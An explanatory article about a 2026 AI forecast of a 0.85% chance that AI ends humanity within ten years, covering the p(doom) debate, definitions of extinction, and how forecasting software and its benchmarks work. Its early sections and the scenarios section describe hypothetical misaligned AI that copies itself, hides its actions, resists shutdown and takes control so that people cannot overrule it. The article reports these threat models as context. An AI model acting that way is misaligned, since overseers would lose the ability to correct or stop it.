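# The 0.85% Estimate of AI Ending Humanity Within Ten Years

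## What the forecast says

In September 2026, the British newspaper The Independent and a forecasting system examined whether artificial intelligence (AI) will end humanity within ten years. The system estimated the chance at about 0.85%, or 1 in 118, after looking at 41 angles and running 108 searches. It is unclear which system it was, who built it, exactly how the question was worded, and what reasons or margin of error came with the estimate.

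An AI forecaster is a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that estimates the probability of a future event. It usually runs inside a program that makes it research the question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one such program whether a new project would halve the rate of common colds by 2040. Within two minutes the program had started three helper models and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. By that standard, 108 searches is an ordinary amount of work, though the count measures effort rather than accuracy.

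Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry that people will use very capable AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that people will lose control of the AI. Loss of control would begin with misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system that could copy itself, hide its actions and resist shutdown might do great harm before anyone stopped it. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and the possibility that AI will improve AI faster than people can follow. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Axios cites, judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

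### The argument of September 2026

Most people who came across the question that month did so through the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on 8 September and had earlier worked at OpenAI. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes a thread on X in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon described the two companies as "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The British broadcaster Gaydio also reported Coxon's prediction that such systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and to acquire power and resources of their own. According to TechSpot, Coxon thought that many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act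 responsibly.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views by the next day. It became far more controversial when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Some people thought Hubinger's reply was a blunder, while others saw it as advertising because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was gathering senators for a briefing. In Britain, a letter asked the prime minister to put the subject on the agenda of the G7 and G20.

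Sceptics criticised the use of p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or some comparable disaster. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that people in the industry have mostly predicted wrongly and that working there makes them less reliable commentators. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked ironically why one should not "just make up a number". Even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has publicly given a p(doom), told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

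A forecast from software doesn't answer Shendruk's complaint, since no AI has ever caused an extinction and a program that searches the web can find no more cases than a person can. It may still seem to settle the dispute, because a program has no shares to sell or employer to defend. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the public will accept from a machine the kind of oddly exact percentage that sounds fake from a person, and that may well be right.

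Two deadlines also got mixed up in the quarrel. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, which is about four years off, and Hubinger of the next ten years. Shendruk restated Hubinger's estimate as a chance that AI destroys us "by 2030", and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) does the same in its headline. If the danger stayed level over the ten years, a 10% chance would come to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, less than half the restated figure. Anyone who expects the danger to grow as the systems improve would put the 2030 figure lower still. The 0.85% is also a ten-year figure, equivalent to roughly 0.085% a year.

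### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

"End humanity" can mean at least three things. The narrowest is extinction, the death of every human. Forecasting studies often cover catastrophe instead, meaning an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or a little over 800 million people today. The third is disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not anyone dies.

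Suppose a small group uses AI to design a virus that kills a billion people in two years before a vaccine stops it. This is a catastrophe but not extinction. It is not disempowerment either, because the survivors still run their own affairs.

Suppose instead that AI systems come to run every country's armies, courts and factories, and people can no longer overrule them or switch them off, but everyone goes on living in comfort. This counts as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction because no one has died, even though humanity has permanently lost control over its future.

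An attack by an AI system that left three thousand people alive on remote islands would be harder to classify. It would far exceed the threshold for a catastrophe and would very likely count as disempowerment too, but strictly it would not be extinction unless the islanders also died out. If the last of them died in 2040, a question with a ten-year limit would already have resolved as "no".

The billion deaths from the virus raise a separate difficulty about the word "AI". People made and released the virus, so whether AI killed its victims depends on whether the question counts human misuse of AI, or only harm that AI systems cause against the wishes of the people in charge of them. If the question doesn't specify this, two forecasters who agree on every fact can give quite different numbers.

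The probability a forecaster gives depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Anything that kills everyone within a few years is also a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction the higher probability. The explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports a study that put both questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe due to AI by 2100, with the deaths falling inside a five-year period, and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2% and 0.4%. The experts' figure for extinction was therefore a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a fifth.

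Those ratios give a feel for what hangs on the wording of the September question. If the system read "end humanity" as extinction, a ratio of four or five would put its chance of a catastrophe at roughly 3.4% to 4.3%. If it read the words as meaning catastrophe, its chance of extinction would be nearer 0.2%. (A ratio that people gave for the rest of the century need not hold for the next ten years, so these are illustrations only.)

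The ratio of extinction to disempowerment depends on what a forecaster thinks an AI system would do once nobody could stop it. A forecaster who expects it to kill everyone soon afterwards will give the two outcomes nearly the same probability. One who expects it to leave people alone, or to keep them alive, will put extinction much lower. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, distinguished between the outcomes in a statement quoted by Axios. Christiano expected that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they "will permanently lose control of it", and that if so "most people could die". The statement presents these deaths only as a possibility, and the death of "most people" would still fall short of extinction.

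Few speakers take that much care, and journalists and researchers often lose the distinction when they repeat a figure. An earlier Independent article, *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*, carried a headline about a 5% chance of extinction, but the survey behind it had asked about extinction "or other extremely bad outcomes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the same 25% as a chance of human extinction.

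### Questions that somebody can settle

Forecasters guard against this sort of slippage by writing questions that state an event and a deadline, with rules fixed in advance for the question's resolution, which means settling it as yes or no. Those rules need to be precise. In the question about colds, "halve the rate of colds" could mean half as many colds in total, or half as many people who catch one in a given year. A human superforecaster gave the same question a range of 5% to 10%, depending on which meaning was intended. The AI forecaster also pointed out that the United States does not routinely count colds across its population, so a real fall of more than half might be hard to demonstrate.

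The rules for resolving a forecast of humanity's end would have to define "end", specify the part AI must play, set a closing date and name who decides the outcome. The last requirement raises a problem peculiar to extinction, because nobody would be left to record a yes. The only resolution anyone will ever see is a no. An honest answer above 0% can therefore never earn credit, so a forecaster who cared only about a good score would answer 0% whatever the evidence.

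This matters particularly for software because developers need many resolved questions to find out whether a program forecasts well. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier attempts to produce such questions automatically relied on recurring data, such as weather and share prices, which limited the range of subjects. A question about tomorrow's share price resolves in a day, so a program can accumulate thousands of such results without any that resemble the question The Independent was looking into.

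### What a chance of 0.85% means

A 0.85% chance is about 1 in 118, since 1 divided by 0.0085 is about 117.6. Anyone who accepts the forecast should consider AI ending humanity by 2036 about as likely as picking the one red ball at random from an urn of 118 balls.

The 0.85% estimate is a degree of belief, based on how strongly the evidence seemed to the system to point one way. It cannot be a measured frequency, like the share of red balls in thousands of draws from an urn, because the next ten years will happen only once. Another forecaster with the same evidence may arrive at a different number without making any error of arithmetic.

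The remaining 99.15% covers every other course the decade could take, so it is not the probability that things go well. On the strict reading, it includes the billion deaths from the virus, the comfortable world that people no longer run, and the three thousand islanders, as well as wars and natural disasters unrelated to AI.

If humanity is still here in 2036, that will be little reason to prefer a forecast of 0.85% to one of 10%, or the reverse. The lower forecast implies a 99.15% chance of survival and the higher one implies 90%, so survival is only about 1.1 times as likely under the lower forecast.

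People can check a forecaster's calibration over many questions, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events given a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. A few hundred questions are enough to test this fairly well at 10%, but very small probabilities need far more. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 118 unrelated events a 0.85% chance, one should happen on average, but there is still a 37% chance that none will. If the true chance of each were only 0.2%, the forecaster would be overstating the danger about fourfold, and the chance that none would happen would be 79%. Seeing none of the 118 events happen would therefore be consistent with either accurate or overstated forecasts.

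Forecasters with no track record on an event commonly start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult here. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 30,000 decades. A crude rule that treats the next decade as one more of the same kind gives a chance of extinction of around 1 in 30,000, about 250 times lower than the system's answer. But nearly all of those decades passed with almost no machinery and no AI, and if humanity had died out in one of them, nobody would be here to count it. Anyone who starts from this record and ends at 0.85% therefore gets almost all of that figure from arguments about what is new.

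In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) offers other starting points by gathering base rates for an AI disaster from several classes of comparable event. The paper separates risks that recur every year, like an asteroid strike, from risks tied to a single occasion, like the invention of a new technology. A yearly risk adds up over the decade. But if the danger comes from building the first superintelligence, the ten-year estimate depends mostly on whether that happens before 2036, so two forecasters who agree about how dangerous the invention is can still differ widely about the decade.

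The second digit of 0.85 is not very meaningful. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, another event without close precedent. One gave 1% and the other gave 2.2%, more than twice as high.

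## How forecasting software arrives at a probability

Two start-ups, FutureSearch and Preseen, make the programs that gave those answers about a treaty. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried both in July 2026. Their answers were closer on the question about colds, where FutureSearch's program gave the 7% estimate and Preseen's gave 8.8%, both within the human superforecaster's range. This suggests that the programs do not produce numbers at random. But programs that read the same web pages can agree and still be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040 how the question turns out.

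Alexander did not accept the treaty figures. Forecasters have mostly proved themselves on questions such as who will win an election, and Alexander thought the treaty too unusual for that record to apply. Human extinction is even more unusual. Alexander also admitted to belonging to a movement that is putting its money into such a treaty, and to rejecting the programs' figures the first time they conflicted with a belief that mattered.

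Each of these programs has a scaffold, which is ordinary software that guides the language model through its research with prepared instructions and tools. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes in unusual detail one that Alur, Stadie and colleagues built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten agents research the question separately, a supervising agent settles their disagreements, and a formula adjusts the result. It is unclear whether the system The Independent used works the same way.

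To measure what a step contributes, developers run the program with and without it on questions that have already resolved, and compare the Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over the questions. A lower score is better. An 80% forecast of something that happens scores 0.04, and a program that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Alur and colleagues tested most of their steps on one set of 498 questions.

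### Framing and splitting the question

Software can write precise questions and the rules for resolving them on its own. Bosse and colleagues had research agents write 1,499 questions on varied subjects and resolve them several months later. But when FutureSearch asked its forecaster what would happen to eight large companies if they fired their chief executives, it found that how the question was worded mattered as much as the forecaster.

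Even when a question is clearly worded, a model may in effect forecast a different event from the one asked about. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* gives several examples from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. One agent was asked, as of 15 October 2025, whether the United States would carry out at least one drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. It gave a probability of 15%, citing Venezuela's air defences and the shortage of troops for a full invasion. On 24 December the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, and the question resolved as yes.

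Another agent gave a 7% chance that international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear site except Bushehr, because talks over the bombed enrichment plants had broken down. A visit to any of about thirteen undamaged sites would also have counted, and inspectors had been visiting some of them since August. Both agents correctly explained why the most extreme version of the event was unlikely, but then used that low probability for the whole question.

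When asked whether AI will "end humanity", a program with this tendency might estimate only the chance that a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. Its answer would then be too low if the question also covered a gradual loss of control. The tendency does less harm if the question is strictly about extinction, but the estimate could still leave out slower routes to extinction.

Many programs also split the question into parts. On colds, FutureSearch's program listed several requirements that would all have to be met, each of which lowers the probability further. Researchers would need to deal with more than 200 viruses after fifty years of failed vaccine work. The project would need to get through trials and approval in time, and its own plan put a product at least five to seven years away. People would then have to keep using something like a nasal spray against a mild illness.

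Separate ways for a disaster to happen have the opposite effect, because each one adds to the total. The Independent's 41 "angles" might have been requirements, routes to disaster, or topics to read about, so their number doesn't show whether splitting the question raised or lowered the answer. A program will also underestimate the probability if it treats linked requirements as independent, and overestimate it if it counts overlapping routes separately.

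The quality of the arguments matters too. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* describes a 2024 program from Jacob Steinhardt's lab that rephrased the question, listed arguments, ranked them and adjusted for biases before choosing a probability. The model could generate weak arguments, as the program's makers acknowledged, so a longer list may simply contain more of them.

### Evidence and base rates

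Early forecasting programs ran a few prepared searches and passed the results to the model. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a move towards agents that research on their own, so each search can depend on the results of the last.

Alur and colleagues compared the two approaches using two commercial search services. Without search, the program scored 0.1230, where lower is better. Prepared searches on the weaker service barely improved the score, to 0.1217, while an agent that chose its own searches on the better service reached 0.1140. The service mattered about as much as the method. Prepared searches on the better service scored 0.1174, slightly better than the 0.1182 scored by an agent searching freely on the weaker one.

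Search can be indispensable for forecasting current events. Alur and colleagues also tested their program on 64 prediction markets (where people bet on future events) that closed in August 2025. It scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, and the second score is worse than always answering 50%.

But *rTaste* (2026) found no measurable benefit on a different kind of question. AI agents read up on a research topic, designed experiments and forecast the results. A model that had seen only the original paper and the written plans did about as well as the agents. Their Brier scores differed by 0.006, which was within the margin of error.

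A likely reason is that news reports often contain the answer to a question about current events, or something close to it, but no article can contain the result of an experiment that hasn't been run. Forecasting extinction is more like forecasting the experiment. The last of 108 searches might find another essay on superintelligence, but it may well repeat an argument found in the first ten.

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for such programs, compared search services over three seasons and found none with a consistent advantage. It also surveyed 39 people who had built programs for its autumn 2025 tournament. Programs that drew on more sources of research tended to score higher, and the winners called language models about 28 times per question, compared with about 7 for the others. This is only weak evidence that more research causes better forecasts, because the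 builders who paid for more research may also have been more careful in other ways.

Finding evidence and judging it are also separate skills. FutureSearch found that Claude Opus 4.6 forecast best when agents did their own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast best when every model received the same evidence. FutureSearch also noticed that agents tend to treat public statements as settled positions rather than as part of a longer-term strategy. That could be a serious weakness in forecasting AI risk, where much of the evidence consists of statements by people with something to gain or lose.

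Searches can also turn up other people's forecasts. When Alur and colleagues gave their program the current betting price on a set of market questions, its score improved from 0.085 to 0.075. They blocked betting sites in their other tests of search so that the program couldn't copy an answer. Anyone who searches for the chance of human extinction will quickly find expert surveys and many p(doom) estimates. If the system that The Independent used relied on these, its 0.85% is partly based on human estimates and shouldn't count as evidence independent of them.

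Agents do some of their research to find base rates, but they tend to keep following a pattern after its cause has gone. In 2025 the Council of the European Union had changed its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes an agent that gave a 95% chance of another change between mid-October and the end of the year, but none came. The earlier changes had been leading up to a deadline in October, and a large package in September had dealt with it. The agent had found this package and noted that it might reduce the need for further action, but still followed the pattern.

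In another example, an agent gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because turnout had not been that high since 2001. Turnout was 2.2 million. An agent estimating the risk of extinction could make the same mistake by relying too heavily on humanity's long record of survival.

### Repeating the forecast

A program may give a different number when asked the same question an hour later. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes this as a problem the company used to see often. Alur and colleagues give several reasons: one run may miss an important article, another may start from the wrong base rate, and a language model's output is partly random.

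The usual remedy is an ensemble, which combines several forecasts. Averaging ten runs improved the Bridgewater program's score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. On a larger set of market questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

Averaging helps only with errors that differ from run to run. FutureSearch ran its agent on the European sanctions question a second time and got 95% again, so the average was just as wrong. Mixing different models can reduce the errors that a single model repeats. In *rTaste*, the average forecast of six models scored 0.179, against 0.192 for the agents that had designed the experiments. The forecasting company Mantic has tested a mixture of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and an open-weight model that it trained for forecasting. It included the open-weight model because that model's errors differ from those of the others. But models trained on much the same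 writing about AI may make the same mistakes about it.

A language model can also read all the runs and combine them into one forecast. When Alur and colleagues had a model read ten forecasts and write its own, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. They had more success with a supervising agent that lists the points on which the runs disagree and searches for facts to settle them. The agent's new forecast replaces the average only if the agent reports high confidence in the change. This method scored 0.1125.

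The supervisor is most useful when the runs' estimates differ because of a fact it can look up. If one run estimates a 0.1% chance of extinction and another estimates 10%, the difference probably comes from assumptions about how a superintelligence would behave, which the supervisor can't settle by searching.

FutureSearch's program now also compares each of its forecasts with those it makes on related questions. Without this check, a program might assign mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The check improved the score by 0.0014 on the first thousand test questions. It is a modest safeguard, because forecasts can be consistent with each other and still all be too low.

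### An invented example with five runs

As an invented example, suppose five runs of a program give extinction probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.8%, 2% and 10%. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine these estimates.

The median is the middle value, 0.8%.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of runs:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n = 13.2% ÷ 5 = 2.64%

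The geometric mean of the odds takes three steps. Convert each probability p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). Multiply the n odds together and take the nth root:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The software then converts the combined odds, O, back into a probability using O ÷ (1 + O). The five odds here are about 0.0010, 0.0030, 0.0081, 0.0204 and 0.1111. The fifth root of their product is about 0.0089, which converts to 0.88%.

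The same five runs therefore give 1 in 125, 1 in 38 or 1 in 114. The choice between the median and the two means would hardly matter for an ordinary question. If the runs had been 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the median would be 50% and both means would be about 53%.

For rare events, the largest forecast dominates the arithmetic mean. The 10% run accounts for 2 of the 2.64 percentage points, while the two lowest runs together account for less than 0.1. If the highest run had given 5% instead, the arithmetic mean would fall to 1.64% and the geometric mean only to 0.76%. Very low forecasts mainly affect the geometric mean. If the lowest run had given 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would drop to 0.35%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change, to 2.62%. The median would stay at 0.8% in both cases.

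The best way to combine the runs' estimates depends on why they disagree. If each run follows a different theory of what AI will do, exactly one theory is right, and there is no way to tell which, then the arithmetic mean is correct. With five runs, a one-in-five chance that the danger is 10% adds 2 percentage points to the combined probability, however small the other four estimates are.

If all five runs instead base their estimates on the same evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, their arithmetic mean will tend to be too high. An error that turns 1% into 10% adds nine percentage points, while one that turns 1% into 0.1% subtracts only 0.9. The median or the geometric mean of the odds will usually be closer. Disagreements about extinction probably come from both causes.

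Results on ordinary questions don't help much in choosing between the median and the mean. Alur and colleagues found that the median of ten runs scored 0.1138 and the arithmetic mean 0.1140, practically a tie. If the 0.85% estimate in September was a median, one of the runs behind it could have given 10%.

### Correcting for bias

Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, which the researchers suspect comes from training on human feedback. In one case, the program had to forecast whether a swimmer would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, with the Paris Olympics in between. It estimated that a record that had stood for 14 years had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for the Games and other unknowns. A one-point change matters little at 98%, but adding a point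 to 0.1% for the same reason would raise it to 1.1%, eleven times the original estimate.

To undo the hedging, the Bridgewater program uses Platt scaling, a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%:

corrected p = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Alur and colleagues set a to the square root of 3, about 1.73, a value they took from earlier theoretical work. The formula turns 60% into 67% and 30% into 19%. It improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervising agent provided. It makes a forecast less accurate whenever the original is on the wrong side of 50%.

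For very small probabilities the effect is drastic, as the five invented runs show:

| Way of combining | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.80% (1 in 125) | 0.024% (about 1 in 4,200) |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.88% (1 in 114) | 0.028% (about 1 in 3,600) |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.64% (1 in 38) | 0.19% (about 1 in 520) |

Little evidence supports a correction of this size for rare events. Most of the improvement that Alur and colleagues measured came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. If an event doesn't happen, lowering its forecast from 30% to 19% improves the Brier score on that question by about 0.055. Lowering the forecast from 0.88% to 0.028% improves it by less than 0.0001, even though this makes the estimated probability about thirty times smaller. A developer could therefore choose a badly wrong correction for tiny probabilities and hardly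 notice it in the scores.

The bias also varies between models. The Bridgewater program ran mainly on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Among the newer models in *rTaste*, GPT-6 Astra and three others gave probabilities that were too high on average, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. A formula that lowers every small probability would tend to improve GPT-6 Astra's forecasts and worsen those of the two Claude models. A formula also can't repair a forecast that doesn't follow from the model's own reasoning. FutureSearch's auditors found four cases in which an agent worked out the right answer, wrote down the arithmetic, and then gave a probability that didn't match it.

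Some developers instead limit the probabilities their program can give, for example to between 1% and 99%. In the Metaculus survey, 38% of the winners did something like this. Such limits make sense in a tournament, where one confident mistake can erase a season's gains, but a program with a 1% floor would give extinction at least a 1% chance regardless of the evidence. The system that The Independent used evidently has no floor that high.

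It is unclear whether the software applied a correction like Bridgewater's. If it did, the combined estimate from its runs was about 6% before the formula reduced it to 0.85%. If it didn't, and its model's forecasts are too close to 50% by as much as the formula assumes, the figure should have been about 0.026%, or 1 in 3,800.

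## How accurate AI forecasters have been

Whether the September estimate needed a correction like that depends on how closely such software's forecasts match what happens. Most tests use the Brier score. For n questions, the formula is:

Brier score = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) ÷ n

Each p is a forecast and each o is an outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so the score is 0.14 ÷ 3, or about 0.047.

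A forecaster may score well only because the questions were easy. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record doesn't show skill. Researchers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust the scores for difficulty, and they use skilled human forecasters as the benchmark.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuous test of AI forecasters. All its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Software generates the other half, called "dataset questions", from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics.

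The Institute compares AI models with 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer models answer different questions, so it adjusts the scores for question difficulty to make them comparable. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081.

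Nine months later the gap had nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the start-up Cassi AI came closest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap this large or larger 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a difference real.

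A test with too few questions can also miss a real difference, and the superforecasters still ranked first in the table the Institute posted with its announcement. On market questions alone, however, Cassi's system ranked above them, the first AI to do so. The Institute thinks these questions are in some ways the better test because many require judgment about one-off events. It concluded that the results fit AI matching the superforecasters better than AI surpassing them.

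Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument. But the Institute itself says that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

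A superforecaster raised another objection in a survey that the Institute published in February. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecaster pointed out that several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one of the systems will eventually beat the human score by chance.

Another problem is that AI forecasters can copy market prices. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market's price for every market question, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 is a perfect match. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, measured how much each forecaster improved on the price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. None clearly did better, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and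 the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to doing so.

The Institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on the benchmark's index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

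These models couldn't search for news, so 51.5 understates how well a research program can do without market prices. Still, the dependence on prices makes the ForecastBench result harder to apply to extinction. No market offers a trustworthy price on the end of humanity, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet that it would happen.

Even an AI forecaster that does its own research may rely on market prices. Good Judgment describes a test in which the Financial Times compared an AI forecaster, market prices and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI did about as well as the market because, as its written reasoning shows, it relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's stayed in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%.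 That one correct forecast is weak evidence that the superforecasters are more skilled.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus compares AI and human forecasters more directly in its FutureEval tournaments, where bots compete against ten professionals it picks for their past accuracy and clear explanations. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of those questions.

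The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the two teams didn't share, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half for each question. The professionals had three days and could discuss their forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

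The scoring rule uses logarithms. When a question resolves as yes, the bot team's score is:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

When a question resolves as no, the same formula applies to the probabilities of no. If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 70%, the bots score −15 if it happens and +29 if it doesn't. An average score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

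| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and an average of −0.26 means a probability about 0.3% lower.

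The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The best individuals still had an edge over the bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did.

Choosing the ten best bots makes a large difference. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. The near-tie therefore applies to the best AI forecasters, and it is unclear whether the system The Independent used is one of them.

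### Parity or a narrow defeat

The Institute wrote of likely parity in July, while Metaculus's headlines in September and December both said the professionals had won. Much of this disagreement is about how to describe a gap too small to tell apart from luck. The Institute calls such a gap likely parity, while Metaculus warns that it "should not be confused with a tie", because 99 questions are too few to establish that the true difference is zero.

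The tests also differ in their human forecasters and their questions. ForecastBench's human scores come from individuals who answered once in 2024, while FutureEval's come from a team of professionals who discuss the questions and forecast in the same week as the bots. The professionals can also use the latest AI tools, so their scores may rise as the models improve. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, where a program can quickly look up years of figures, and the other half come with a market price. Metaculus's staff write the questions for FutureEval.

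Timing explains some of the dispute. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as saying that professionals had led every comparison "by a large margin". That fairly described the results up to mid-2025, but the spring result, which Metaculus published in September, made it outdated.

The spring margin of error ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so the professionals might be anywhere from about five points ahead to about two behind. Either gap would be far smaller than the 20 points of a year earlier. The best bots are probably now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

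### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots answer fifty or sixty questions each season. In the summer 2025 cup, Mantic's bot came eighth of 549 and was the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a news report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Mantic's bot came fourth in the fall 2025 cup. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third.

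*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer cup with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. Early in the summer, Metaculus's forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning the cup at 15%. The Economist reported on the cup in September, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites its article as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans.

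The cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. It has so few questions that luck has a large effect on the rankings. Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the people in spring's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, while one of Preseen's bots had dropped from the top ten to about 40th. Most entrants are amateurs, and many answer only some of the questions. A simpler bot that Metaculus entered in spring 2026 would have ranked 33rd among all 1,130 people, and also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

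Even de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the cup standings to exhibition results. He credits much of the bots' success to diligence. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. A person could do the same work but would rarely have the time. That advantage matters much less when forecasting extinction, because there is so little to look up.

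### Conditional questions

Nearly all the questions in these contests simply ask what will happen. A conditional forecast instead gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the models didn't seem to fully understand the concept.

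Researchers in the field told Alexander they expected this skill to improve gradually. They thought AI was still worse at it than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They were preparing a new test to find out.

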